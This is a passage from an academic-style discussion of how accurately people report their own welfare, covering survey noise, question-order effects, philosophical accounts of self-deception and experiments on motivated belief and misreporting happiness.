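People's recollections agreed with their scores in about 46 per cent of cases. The row and column totals imply that about 38 per cent would have agreed by chance. This is a poor result, but faulty memory doesn't explain all of it, because the scores are noisy too. A woman who felt unusually low on the day of last year's survey may show a rise this year that doesn't reflect a real improvement.

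Random error cannot explain the direction of the disagreements. People claimed improvements missing from their scores twice as often as they claimed declines missing from them. The pattern also depended on how satisfied they were now. Among those who currently answered 6, 23 per cent reported such an improvement and only 3 per cent such a decline. Dissatisfied people tended to exaggerate how much worse their lives had become. We would expect random errors in the current score to produce the opposite pattern, because an accidentally high score this year would show up as a rise, and someone who said she was more satisfied would then count as correct.

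Prati and Senik interpreted these gaps as errors of memory, but in their later work on national happiness they treated most of a similar gap as evidence of rescaling, a change in how people use the scale. A satisfied woman whose life keeps improving may still answer 6 each time because she is saving 7 for something better. She would then be right to remember that her life had improved, even though her scores stayed the same. We can't tell from the British data alone how often this happens.

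Another experiment supports the view that memory is partly at fault. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Many changed their minds as a result, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had always held the new view. These students understated how much they had changed, whereas satisfied people in Britain overstated it. Both groups may have inferred the past from the present, the students by assuming that their opinions are stable and the satisfied people by assuming that a good life has been getting better.

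### Sunshine and politics

In 1983 Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported that people interviewed by telephone on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives than those interviewed on rainy days. The difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people judge their lives partly by how they feel at the moment, unless something reminds them that the feeling has another cause. Many psychologists took the study as proof that answers about life satisfaction were little more than reports of mood.

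That conclusion was always too strong, given the correlation of about 0.6 between people's answers two weeks apart. If an answer is the sum of a lasting part and a passing part that is unrelated from one survey to the next, then

correlation = variance of lasting part ÷ total variance.

Passing influences of every kind, including mood, misheard questions and the weather, could therefore explain at most about 40 per cent of the differences between people's answers.

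Larger studies have not confirmed the original weather effect. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless matched survey answers from more than a million Americans to the local weather and found no reliable effect on life satisfaction. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues found generally small effects in nine studies of mood, some of which repeated the original experiments. The question isn't completely closed, since John Feddersen and colleagues detected an effect of sunshine in a large Australian survey in 2016. Even a real weather effect would distort a national average very little, because interviews are spread across many days and towns.

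The order of the questions can distort the results much more, because it affects everyone who takes the survey. Angus Deaton and Arthur Stone studied a Gallup survey in which some Americans answered questions about politics just before rating their lives and others did not. *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) notes that people who answered the political questions first gave lower ratings on average. Suppose such questions lower the average by half a point. If a statistics office adds them to its survey this year, national satisfaction will appear to fall from 7.0 to 6.5 even though nobody's life has changed. If it asks them in the same place every year, most of the error will cancel when we compare one year with the next.

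The people who had just been thinking about politics may not have made a mistake. The state of the country is part of how some people's lives are going, and the earlier questions may have reminded them to include it. But a measure that depends on such reminders is a poor basis for comparing surveys with different questionnaires.

### Thinking aloud about a number

Fabian and colleagues interviewed about 100 people in Britain, for 30 to 60 minutes each, to find out how people arrive at their answers to life-satisfaction questions. They asked participants to think aloud, then questioned them about their reasoning. The interviews supported earlier evidence that these questions measure something real, and also revealed systematic differences in how people answered.

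Many people never used the top of the scale. If the nurse thinks a 10 would mean nothing in her life could improve, she may keep answering 8 through several good years. This makes the scale less sensitive to changes among satisfied people. The answer people consider ideal may also vary between countries. Fabian and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese respondents put the "desired condition" at 8.3 on average, whereas British respondents think of 10 as ideal.

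Older people were more likely to describe how their lives had gone, while younger people were more likely to describe how their lives were going. This fits Benjamin and colleagues' finding that younger adults give more weight to the past week. People also rarely said they had treated the steps of the scale as equal, and major events such as illness seemed to change what the numbers meant to them.

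These findings come from a first draft and a small group of people, so they are better evidence that such differences exist than of how common they are. Nisbett and Wilson's objection also applies to the method, because someone who spends half an hour explaining why she said 7 may make up some of the explanation. Her account of what she was thinking about is more reliable than her account of how much each thought affected her answer. For example, we have little reason to doubt an old man who says he was looking back over his whole life.

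### Asking what people can answer

People are best at reporting definite feelings they have now or had very recently. "Did you feel any pain in the past hour?" requires little memory and no theory about causes. "How much has your job reduced your happiness over the past five years?" requires the nurse to remember thousands of days, add them up and imagine how they would have gone in another job. She will probably have an answer, and may be sure of it, but the experiments give us little reason to rely on it.

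Researchers can often avoid asking people to sum up their feelings or explain what caused them. To study the effect of changing jobs, for example, they can repeatedly ask nurses how they feel at that moment, add up the answers themselves, and compare nurses who change jobs with similar nurses who stay. This asks each nurse only for the information she has the best access to.

Fabian accepts that these momentary measures suffer less from problems of scale, but he doesn't equate mood with welfare. Most of them still ask for a rating, so people can differ in how they use the numbers. They also can't record a tension that the nurse has stopped noticing, however often they prompt her. Her husband or a colleague may be a better judge of that.

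Questions about life satisfaction are harder to answer than questions about pain but easier than questions about causes. People can judge how satisfied they are with their lives without knowing how they reached that judgment. We can usually take the judgment as sincere and partly stable, but we should be more sceptical when people say their satisfaction has risen since last year or explain why it has.

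## What is self-deception about one's own welfare, and why would it arise?

People are sometimes wrong about their lives because they have a motive to be. Suppose our nurse tells an interviewer that her marriage is happy. Her friends would be surprised to hear it, because she and her husband hardly speak, and she volunteers for extra shifts on the weekends when he is at home.

Suppose a woman says her marriage is happy, but her friends think it is unhappy. She may not know better. If her own parents hardly spoke, she may think all marriages are like this. She may also be lying, because she knows she is unhappy and doesn't want to tell a stranger. Or she may be deceiving herself. She has seen enough to conclude that the marriage is unhappy, but she hasn't done so because she badly wants it to be happy. She may also be right, because her friends' opinion is out of date. Perhaps she kept believing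 in the marriage through a bad year and was patient with her husband, and he became kinder in return.

| Explanation | Does she believe her answer? | Is it true? | What might change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes | No | Learning how other couples live |
| Lying | No | No | A promise that nobody will find out |
| Self-deception | Yes, or thinks she does | No | Losing the motive, or evidence too strong to explain away |
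| Hope that came true | Yes | Yes | The marriage getting worse |

Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, separates the first explanation from the third. When we call someone self-deceived, we mean that her false belief does not come merely from stupidity or a lack of information. Self-deception also differs from deliberately avoiding the truth. If the nurse says "I don't think about my marriage, because I'd rather not know", she knows that she is avoiding it.

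The same belief can be self-deception at one time and hope at another. Mele (1998) points out in *Real Self-Deception* that a person is self-deceived in believing something only if it is false. During the bad year, the nurse was self-deceived in thinking her marriage was happy. If that belief then helped make the marriage happy, she is no longer self-deceived, although her belief and her reasons for holding it haven't changed.

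### How can anyone fool herself?

When one person lies to another, the liar knows a truth that the victim doesn't. If the nurse lies to herself in the same way, she must believe both that her marriage is unhappy and that it is happy, which seems impossible. She must also carry out a plan to mislead herself without noticing it, because such a plan would rarely work if she knew about it.

Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold both beliefs. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains, he distinguished believing two contradictory things from believing a contradiction. The nurse can believe that her marriage is unhappy and also believe that it is happy, as long as she never combines them into the belief that it is both. Davidson thought that a mind could keep such beliefs apart without containing two agents. On his view, the unwelcome belief also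 helps cause the welcome one, because believing that her marriage is unhappy gives her a reason to persuade herself that it is happy.

Mele thinks this demands too much of self-deceivers. Deceiving someone can simply mean causing her to believe something false, which people often do by accident. He proposes that a person deceives herself if she acquires a false belief, her motives bias how she treats the evidence, this biased treatment causes the belief, and the evidence she has favours the opposite conclusion. She need not intend to deceive herself or ever believe the truth.

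In Mele's main example, Sam has always trusted his wife Sally, with good reason. Lately she comes home late twice a week, and a friend has seen her at a theatre with a Mr Jones. Sam reasons that a woman having an affair would hide it, so the theatre visit suggests she isn't having one. He asks Sally for an explanation and accepts it. His attention wanders whenever the subject comes up, and when he does investigate, he finds obscure evidence in her favour while missing obvious evidence against her. Sam could take each of these steps because he wants Sally to be faithful, without knowing that she isn't.

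Mele supports this with an experiment by Ziva Kunda, who gave 161 students an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while the difference among men was much smaller. When the article described a milder danger, the heavy-consuming women were as convinced as the others. They had apparently read the evidence more critically when it threatened them, and we don't need to suppose that any of them secretly believed the claim.

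Psychologists have also tried to show that people hold both beliefs at once. George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had people keep a forearm in cold water for as long as they could bear it, then told some that lasting longer was a sign of a healthy heart and others that lasting less time was. On a second trial, many people's times shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied trying to change them. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied it believed they had not tried, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele replies that someone can act on a motive without believing at any level that she is doing so, so the second belief adds nothing to the explanation.

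The nurse's extra shifts are harder for Mele to explain, because she behaves like someone who knows that her marriage is unhappy. He answers that a suspicion would be enough. If she thinks there is a fair chance that her marriage is in trouble, she has a reason to stay away from home, even if she believes on balance that it is happy. Some critics think a suspicion is too weak to explain people whose behaviour consistently contradicts what they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes the dispute as partly about which cases are typical, and Davidson's account may fit some people while Mele's fits others.

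The difference matters for survey design. If Davidson is right about the nurse, she has an accurate opinion of her marriage, and a clever enough question might bring it out. If Mele is right, she has no accurate opinion to report. An interviewer could still ask how sure she is, since a suspicion may show up as doubt, but would learn more from a record of how she felt at home each evening.

### Facts, verdicts and feelings

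The nurse could be deceiving herself about three things. She might be wrong about a fact, such as whether her husband is faithful. She might know all the facts but judge them wrongly, for example by telling herself that silence shows how well two people understand each other. Or she might be wrong about her present feelings, and describe herself as content on evenings when she is miserable.

A woman who deceives herself only about her husband's fidelity may really enjoy her evenings. In that case a hedonist has nothing to correct in her report of her welfare, but the report is still too high on a desire theory.

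Self-deception about a verdict is harder to identify, because there may be no independent standard to judge the verdict by. A couple who rarely speak may suit each other well. We can call the nurse's verdict self-deceived only if it conflicts with her own standards, for example if she would pity a friend in the same marriage.

She may also be wrong about her own verdict. According to one theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Eric Funkhouser and Jordi Fernández, the self-deceiver believes she holds the welcome belief but doesn't. The nurse would then think she was satisfied with her marriage while judging it a failure, which would explain why she says one thing and does another. Her answer would be sincere but would misreport her satisfaction.

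Self-deception about feelings is the most serious kind for a hedonist, who wants to measure feelings. It is probably limited to the mild or complicated feelings that people misjudge anyway. For example, a woman with a reason to overlook her boredom or tension could easily call it tiredness.

### Comfort and perseverance

The obvious reason for believing that a bad marriage is good is that the truth hurts. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) turned this idea into an economic model. People enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads them to make worse decisions. In the two-period version, a person's well-being is

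W = ½ (utility she expects) + ½ (utility she will get on average),

leaving aside a discount for time. She acts on her beliefs, so the second half suffers when they are wrong.

They showed that in their model the best beliefs are usually a little too optimistic. A person with accurate beliefs is already making the best decision she can, so small departures from that decision matter very little. If the ideal amount to save is $500 a month, saving $490 does almost no harm. But the pleasure of expecting a richer future grows in proportion to the optimism, even when the optimism is slight.

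People sometimes avoid the truth even when this harms them. Economists have found that some people decline to be tested for serious diseases. Managers misremember past feedback on their performance in ways that keep them overconfident. Refusing a test is hard to explain except by a wish not to know the result, though people may also fear what an employer or a relative would do with it.

A second possible benefit is motivation. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that someone with weak willpower may do better if she overrates her abilities, because she will then persist with a task she would otherwise abandon too early. The nurse's patience during her bad year would be an example. The same optimism can keep someone at a task she ought to abandon. Van Leeuwen describes a businesswoman with a failing firm who takes out a loan because she has convinced herself that profits are on the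 way.

These benefits could explain why individuals keep comforting beliefs, but not why humans evolved the capacity for them, since natural selection doesn't favor a trait just because it makes people feel good. Optimism must also have helped people survive or reproduce, perhaps by making them persevere. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett suggested that flattering illusions about partners and children aid reproduction by making the children more likely to thrive.

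### Persuading others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed instead that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others. Liars give themselves away by sweating or avoiding people's eyes, whereas someone who believes what she is saying has nothing to hide. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) adds that self-deception spares people the mental effort of lying. The nurse might have come to believe in her marriage because she had to convince her children or her husband's parents of it.

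Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested this on 288 people in Munich. Everyone took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half then learned that they would have short face-to-face meetings with other participants, and could win €15 by convincing them that they had done well on the test. Before the meetings, all 288 privately estimated their chances of being in the top half of their group, and could earn money for an accurate estimate.

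The private estimates can distinguish self-deception from lying, because someone who only planned to bluff would have no reason to exaggerate in private. Those who expected to persuade others put their chances at 62.0 per cent on average, and the rest put theirs at 57.8. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it is not significant if one unusually modest person in the second group is excluded. In a follow-up with 400 people, the gap was larger, with averages of 60.8 and 54.4 per cent.

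Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether confidence helps people persuade others. Before the meetings, a computer gave each contestant a hint about their result that was right three times out of four, so some became more confident by luck. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the other participants' estimates of a contestant's chances by about 0.32 points, partly because confident people claimed more and partly because of how they came across. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance when they expected to have to persuade others. When these people could gather information about how they had done, they did so in ways likely to bring good news.

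In a later field study, *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters on 19 motions at four international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign people to argue for or against a motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion rated factual claims that supported it as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than debaters arguing against it did. Debaters also became more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms, where their own skill made no difference. The gaps between the two sides did not clearly shrink after debaters had heard each other's arguments for an hour.

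The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on factual claims, but no less bias in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores, as we would expect from Trivers's theory.

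However, the debaters may have become biased without wanting to persuade themselves. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the bias arose partly because debaters thought up more arguments for their own side and failed to allow for this. Spending 15 minutes collecting arguments for one position might sway anyone, even someone who doesn't care which side is right. The Munich experiment is better evidence of a motive, because people there learned nothing new about their performance before their confidence rose.

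Other objections concern the theory itself. *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011) cites evidence that people are poor at detecting lies. If so, a liar has little to gain from believing her own story. Critics described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy add that someone who doesn't care about the truth could persuade others just as well and would still know the facts when she needed them. In many cases the self-deceiver is also the only person fooled, like the nurse whose friends all know about her marriage.

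McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, suggest that in such cases the speaker is her own audience. People learn about themselves partly from what they say and do, so a woman may keep repeating that she is happily married because each repetition gives her a little reassuring evidence that it is true. This fits the people in Quattrone and Tversky's experiment, who behaved in ways that suggested their own hearts were healthy. It also explains why self-deceivers can sound as if they don't quite believe what they say.

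The experiments, which are about test scores and political motions, show that a motive can shift a belief by a few points within minutes, but not how far years of marriage might shift one. If Trivers's theory does apply to marriage, a confidential survey won't remove the error, because the nurse will still hold the belief she formed to persuade her husband's parents, even though she has nobody to persuade when she fills in the form.

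### When being wrong is cheap

Motives don't bias every belief we care about. Mele explains this by how much harm different mistakes would do us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a brand of chocolate and would hate to learn that the firm exploits farmers. Wrongly believing the firm innocent would do him little harm, so he needs a lot of evidence to change his mind. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, the same mistake could ruin his reputation, and he would be quicker to notice the evidence. The theory also covers people who believe the worst. A jealous husband who dreads being made a fool of may suspect a faithful wife because he thinks misplaced trust would be worse for him than unfounded suspicion.

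An illustrative model with invented numbers shows what this could do to satisfaction surveys. Suppose a person's life has true quality q on a scale from 0 to 10, and she comes to hold the belief m about it that maximises

a·m − (c/2)(m − q)².

Here a is the benefit of each extra point of belief, and c is how costly it is to be wrong. Nobody consciously picks a belief in this way. The formula describes where her motives would push it. An extra point of belief always brings a, and its cost grows with the size of the error, at the rate c(m − q). The two balance when a = c(m − q), so

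m = q + a/c.

If a is above zero, she always overrates her life, and she overrates it more when mistakes do less harm. We can compare the nurse, who cannot leave her marriage for now, with a neighbour who is deciding whether to leave hers. Both have a = 1, and both report exactly what they believe.

| | True quality (q) | Cost of error (c) | Reported (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, who cannot leave | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
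| Neighbour, who can | 4 | 2 | 4.5 |

The nurse has a worse life than her neighbour but gives hers a higher score. She can believe what she likes about her marriage because nothing depends on what she believes, whereas her neighbour could lose years through a mistake.

The model also implies that a policy can improve people's lives while lowering the welfare they report. Suppose the government makes divorce affordable, and the nurse's cost of error rises from 0.5 to 2. She now has a decision to make, so she looks at her marriage more honestly, and her score falls from 5 to 3.5 before anything in her life has changed. If she then leaves and the quality of her life rises from 3 to 4, she will report 4.5, which is half a point lower than before the reform.

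These results depend on the two women having the same motive. A woman who could leave her husband but has stayed may have a stronger motive to believe she chose well. If the neighbour's a were 3, she would report 5.5, and the ranking would be correct again. The evidence that people deceive themselves less when errors have worse consequences is also weak, since making the prize ten times larger at the debating competitions had no clear effect. But even with the larger prize, the debaters' bias cost them only about €2 each on average, so the result is a poor guide to decisions about a marriage.

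### Is the comfort a gain in itself?

For a hedonist, only part of the nurse's exaggeration is error, because a comforting belief is pleasant. Suppose we measure comfort and the harm from mistakes in the same points as the quality of her life. By overrating her life by 2 points, the nurse gains 2 points of comfort and loses (0.5/2) × 2² = 1 point through her mistakes. Her welfare is therefore 4. It would be 3 if she rated her life accurately, and she reports 5 on the survey. By the same calculation, her neighbour's welfare is 4.25. Half of each woman's exaggeration is a real gain, but the survey still wrongly ranks the nurse above her neighbour.

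This assumes that *a* stands for comfort. If the nurse believes in her marriage because the belief helps her convince her husband's parents, it may bring her no pleasure, and her score would then be too high by 2 points or more. Two people can therefore exaggerate equally but differ in welfare, depending on why they deceive themselves. We cannot use Brunnermeier and Parker's model to learn whether comfort is good for people, because their definition of well-being already includes it. They note that if well-being excludes anticipation, accurate beliefs are best.

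Even a hedonist should worry that the nurse has misjudged how much being wrong harms her. People who don't want to face a decision may tell themselves there is no decision to make. If she could in fact leave, so that her true c is 2, her 2 points of comfort lower her welfare by (2/2) × 2² = 4 points, mostly because she misses out on better years. Her welfare is then 1, though she still reports 5.

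On a desire theory, the comfort counts only if she wants it. She mainly wants a happy marriage, and believing she has one doesn't give her that. She may also want peace of mind, and some people would honestly say they'd rather not know. Some theorists ask what she would want if she knew all the facts, but knowing them would remove the comfort. They have to ask instead what the nurse, if informed, would want for her uninformed self. She could reasonably answer either way, depending on whether there was still time to leave.

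Objective list theorists who count knowledge as a good will say that she loses something even if she never finds out and could have done nothing about it. Other philosophers have objected more to the false belief's effects on the person who holds it than to the belief itself. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Butler argued that people who deceive themselves about their own conduct become unable to correct it. If the nurse's coldness is part of what is wrong with the marriage, her belief that all is well comforts her but takes away her reason to change, and her husband suffers some of the harm.

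## How far does self-deception distort what people report?

We can say that an imaginary nurse rates her marriage two points too high because we have invented the truth along with her answer. With a real nurse, we have only the answer. Any error in it has two parts:

report − truth = (report − belief) + (belief − truth).

The first part of the error is impression management, the amount a person knowingly adds for her audience. The second is what she gets wrong about her own welfare, whether through self-deception or an honest mistake. If her true score is 4, an answer of 7 could contain three points of impression management, three points of self-deception, or some of each.

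When asked how happy they are compared with others, people on average put themselves above average. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, point out that this does not prove people exaggerate, because the answers could be sincere and even reasonable. A nurse may judge happiness by friendship and her neighbour by gardening, and each may do better than most people by her own standard. People may also underestimate how happy others are because the news is full of misfortune.

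### Separating what people want from their mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result about behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value to her of each action in each situation, and a planner p, the rule that turns her values into behaviour, with all her biases built in. An observer who sees only her behaviour π knows only that

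p(R) = π.

For any R, however strange, some p produces exactly the behaviour he sees. The nurse, for example, volunteers for shifts when her husband is at home. She may want to avoid him and be acting sensibly. She may long to be with him but always do the opposite of what would help. Or she may want nothing at all and work those shifts from blind habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer would not show which is right.

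Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest account doesn't settle the matter either. They measured an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The second account, which most people would call absurd, is the sensible one with two minus signs, −p and −R, so it is about equally short. The account based on habit is close to the shortest possible because it leaves out her values. They argue, less formally, that a realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects her.

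Answering a survey is also behaviour, so it has the same problem. If everyone reported 10 minus their true satisfaction, we could not tell from the answers alone. We dismiss that possibility because we assume people roughly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and think we rely on them whenever we judge someone irrational. The nurse's friends assume that a woman who avoids her husband is not happily married to him. They are probably right, but they did not learn this by watching her. Her own opinion of how rational she is can't replace such assumptions, because even the order of the questions can change people's judgments of their own values.

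Researchers can therefore estimate how far people misreport their welfare only by making assumptions about the errors. Their studies are best judged by how believable those assumptions are.

### Asking people how they would answer

Andreoni and colleagues assumed that people can foresee their own exaggeration and will admit to it. In a 2023 online survey, they asked 466 people in relationships to imagine breaking up within the next week. Participants predicted how happy they would feel on a typical day two months later, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also predicted what they would answer if a survey asked them how happy they were then. Half the participants got the questions in the opposite order. Andreoni and colleagues call the difference between the two answers self-reported misreporting.

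On average, people expected to report 0.57 points more happiness than they would feel. Forty-nine per cent expected to overstate their happiness and 13 per cent to understate it. The average gap was 0.49 among another 240 people, who imagined the death of a loved one, and 0.01 among 198 employees who imagined a promotion. There was also no clear gap among 58 people without jobs who imagined being hired for their dream job.

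The researchers also questioned people who had been through these events in the previous six months. Ninety people recalling a breakup said they would have overstated their happiness by 0.61 points on average. The average for 60 bereaved people was in the same direction, but the estimate was too imprecise to establish a gap.

Someone asked two nearly identical questions may assume that the answers should differ. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also compared people who had so far answered only the question about feelings with people who had so far answered only the one about reports. These gaps were larger, at 0.73 for a breakup and 0.78 for a bereavement. A general urge to give two different answers would also have produced a gap for promotions.

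Because the exaggeration depends on what has happened to people, it doesn't cancel out when we compare them. Suppose a breakup lowers happiness by 1.5 points and a pay rise increases it by 1.5. If people conceal 0.57 points of the misery but report the pay rise accurately, the breakup will seem to lower their happiness by only 0.93 points. An economist who used these answers to work out how much money would make up for a breakup would get a figure 38 per cent too low.

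When the researchers controlled for how people expected to feel after the event, those who expected to exaggerate more also reported being happier at the time of the survey. This held in six of seven groups and was statistically significant in four. It suggests that people exaggerate in their ordinary answers too, though those who tend to choose high numbers might produce a similar pattern without hiding anything.

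### A check with coins

Nobody can verify these gaps directly, so Andreoni and colleagues tested their method on coin flips, where they knew what honest reports would average. They asked 202 people to flip a coin ten times in private and paid them 10 cents for every head they reported. Honest reports would average 5 heads, but the actual average was 5.59, an exaggeration of 0.59. Another 212 people read the same instructions and said what they would have reported. Their answers averaged 5.57, which predicts an exaggeration of 0.57.

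The predictions also varied with luck. People told to imagine fewer than four heads expected to add an average of 1.16 heads, while those told to imagine more than six expected to add 0.09. This resembles the difference between breakups and promotions, although someone who has thrown nine heads has little room to exaggerate. People imagining a promotion had more room, since they expected to feel about 5 out of 7.

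The close match is good evidence that people will admit in advance that they would deliberately exaggerate, at least when the lie is small and harmless. But it is not evidence about self-deception, because someone who throws four heads and reports six knows that she threw four.

### Bad forecasts or brave faces?

People may seem worse at forecasting their feelings than they are because they conceal some of their misery after bad events. Andreoni and colleagues estimated how much of the apparent error this concealment could explain.

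| | Breakup | Death of a loved one |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness forecast by people imagining the event | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Happiness reported by people who had been through it | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Apparent forecasting error | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Share that exaggeration may explain | 40–51% | 22–35% |

The lower figure in each range is based on everyone's answers, and the higher one on only each person's first answer. Even the higher figures leave a substantial error unexplained. Rescaling after a loss may account for some of it.

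The breakup comparison has another weakness, because the people who had separated were not the ones who made the forecasts. Many had presumably left unhappy relationships, so they had less to mourn than contented couples imagining a breakup. The bereavement figures don't have this problem, because few people have any control over when a relative dies.

### Why a foreseen gap looks like impression management

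To predict that she will say 5 while feeling 3, the nurse must know that she would feel 3. If she expected to deceive herself completely, she would answer 5 to both questions. In terms of the equation, people can readily foresee the gap between their report and their belief, but not the gap between their belief and the truth.

Some people may nevertheless know themselves well enough to foresee their own self-deception. The nurse might remember telling herself she was fine after her last breakup and expect to do so again. Andreoni and colleagues note that people have less need to repress feelings about an event that may never happen, so they may describe those feelings more honestly than current ones. Answers about past breakups are even harder to classify. A man who felt 3 but would have said 5 may have been hiding his misery from others, or he may have fooled himself at the time and realised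 it later.

Andreoni and colleagues argue that people also like to seem honest, so they probably understate how much they would exaggerate. If so, the average exaggeration after a breakup or a bereavement is at least half a point. But we can learn little from this figure about the nurse who sincerely calls her marriage happy, because she doesn't think she is exaggerating.

### Parents and the price of children

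A better way to detect self-deception is to give some people a motive to believe something and see whether their answers change. The Munich experiment on intelligence tests did this, and also paid people for accurate private estimates. Researchers who study happiness can still vary the motive, but they can't pay for accurate reports because they have no correct answers to check them against.

In *Idealizing parenthood to rationalize parental investments* (2011), Richard Eibach and Steven Mock tested whether the high cost of raising children leads parents to convince themselves that parenthood is enjoyable. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Myth of Joyful Parenthood*, eighty parents read a government estimate that raising a child to age 18 costs more than $190,000. Half of them also read that grown-up children often support their ageing parents. The parents then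 said whether they felt uneasy or bothered and how much they agreed with statements, for example that nothing is more rewarding than raising a child.

Parents who had read only about the costs of parenthood idealised it more. They also felt more uneasy if asked about unease first, but not if given the chance to praise parenthood first. In a second experiment, parents reminded only of the costs said they enjoyed time with their children more than other parents did, and planned to spend more of their next day off with them.

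A few paragraphs about money can hardly have changed how much the parents had enjoyed past evenings with their children. If that is right, the reminder changed the reports without changing the experiences they described. We still don't know which group was closer to the truth, because parents who had not just read about costs could have been underrating the pleasure of their children's company.

The parents may also have been trying to impress the researchers. Someone who has just learned that her children will cost $190,000 may want to show that she doesn't resent it. The parents' unease disappeared, which suggests that they really did reassure themselves, but a parent who has just declared that nothing is more rewarding than raising children may be embarrassed to admit to unease. The parents also only said that they planned to spend more time with their children. If they did so and enjoyed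 it, their belief would have become partly true. Eibach said in Scientific American's *The Myth of Joyful Parenthood* that convincing themselves does lead parents to spend more time with their children.

No direct replication of these experiments appears to have been published, and the theory behind them, cognitive dissonance, did poorly in a large test. The theory holds that people change their beliefs to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm* reports a test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants, some of whom wrote essays against their own opinions. If the theory is right, people who feel free to refuse should change their minds more than people who have no choice, because having no choice gives them an excuse. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

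People did change their minds more after writing against their own opinion than after writing a neutral essay. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* quotes one of the researchers as saying that this tends to support the theory. But thinking up arguments for a view may make it more convincing to anyone, as may have happened to the debaters. Similarly, reminding parents what children cost may simply bring to mind why they wanted them. The parenthood study therefore suggests self-deception, but it isn't enough on its own to justify correcting survey answers.

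### Who says "I never regret my decisions"?

Researchers can also check whether people who tend to flatter themselves report more happiness. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus designed a questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, with one part that covers impression management and another that covers self-deceptive enhancement, meaning sincere but unrealistically favourable descriptions of oneself. Pacific Standard's *Happiness* gives examples from the second part, including "I never regret my decisions" and "I am a completely rational person". Almost nobody is completely rational, so people who strongly agree with many such statements are probably overrating themselves.

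Wojcik, Hovasapian and colleagues (2015) used this scale in *Conservatives report, but liberals display, greater happiness* to investigate why American conservatives report being more satisfied with their lives than liberals do. Among 1,433 visitors to a research website, conservatism correlated at 0.10 with life satisfaction and at 0.16 with self-deceptive enhancement. When the researchers compared people with the same enhancement score, the relationship between conservatism and satisfaction fell by about half, from 0.09 points of satisfaction per step on the political scale to 0.04. After they also allowed for age, income and similar characteristics, the remaining relationship was too small to distinguish from zero.

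Self-enhancement predicted satisfaction much better than politics did. Politics alone explained 1 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and politics and self-enhancement together explained 12 per cent, which implies a correlation of about 0.34 between self-enhancement and satisfaction. That estimate is uncertain, because earlier research cited by Wojcik and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between self-enhancement and reported happiness.

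### Smiles and speeches

Wojcik and colleagues saw two possible explanations for the questionnaire results. Conservatives might flatter themselves when they answer surveys, or their flattering view of themselves might make them happier. If they really were happier, we might expect them to show it when nobody was asking, so the researchers looked at how people spoke and smiled.

In the 2013 record of the US Congress, members who were more conservative used slightly fewer positive words. Over 18 years of such records, Democrats used 13.65 positive words for every negative one and Republicans 11.50. In their official photographs, conservative members also smiled less intensely, particularly with the muscles around the eyes. These muscles are a better sign of real enjoyment than the corners of the mouth, which people can lift at will.

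The researchers found similar differences outside politics. Among about 47,000 tweets, those by followers of the Republican Party's account were less likely to contain happy emoticons than those by followers of the Democratic Party's. On LinkedIn, 19 per cent of employees at conservative organisations smiled with the mouth but not the eyes, compared with 10 per cent at liberal ones.

All these differences were small, and some were no longer statistically significant after the researchers allowed for sex and ethnicity. The behaviour and the satisfaction scores also came from different people, so the study never compares a person's answer with her own smile. Members of Congress choose their words and pose for their photographs, so impression management could influence both.

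The comparison works only if a smile or a cheerful word means the same in both groups. Smiling in photographs is partly a matter of custom. The British Psychological Society describes an attempt to replicate a well-known finding that baseball players with broader smiles in photographs lived longer. Players born earlier rarely smiled for the camera and died younger. Once the researchers allowed for year of birth, smiling no longer predicted how long a player lived. If smiling customs also differ between conservative and liberal workplaces, the LinkedIn photographs may be poor evidence of who is happier.

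Wojcik and colleagues warn against concluding that liberals are "objectively" happier, since there is no gold standard for happiness. No one appears to have directly replicated their study. A rival explanation of the gap is that conservatives are more satisfied because they see existing inequalities as fair. An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Why Are Conservatives Happier Than Liberals?*, lists one failed attempt to confirm this explanation. That makes it less likely but doesn't show that self-deception is the right explanation.

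### Should researchers subtract it?

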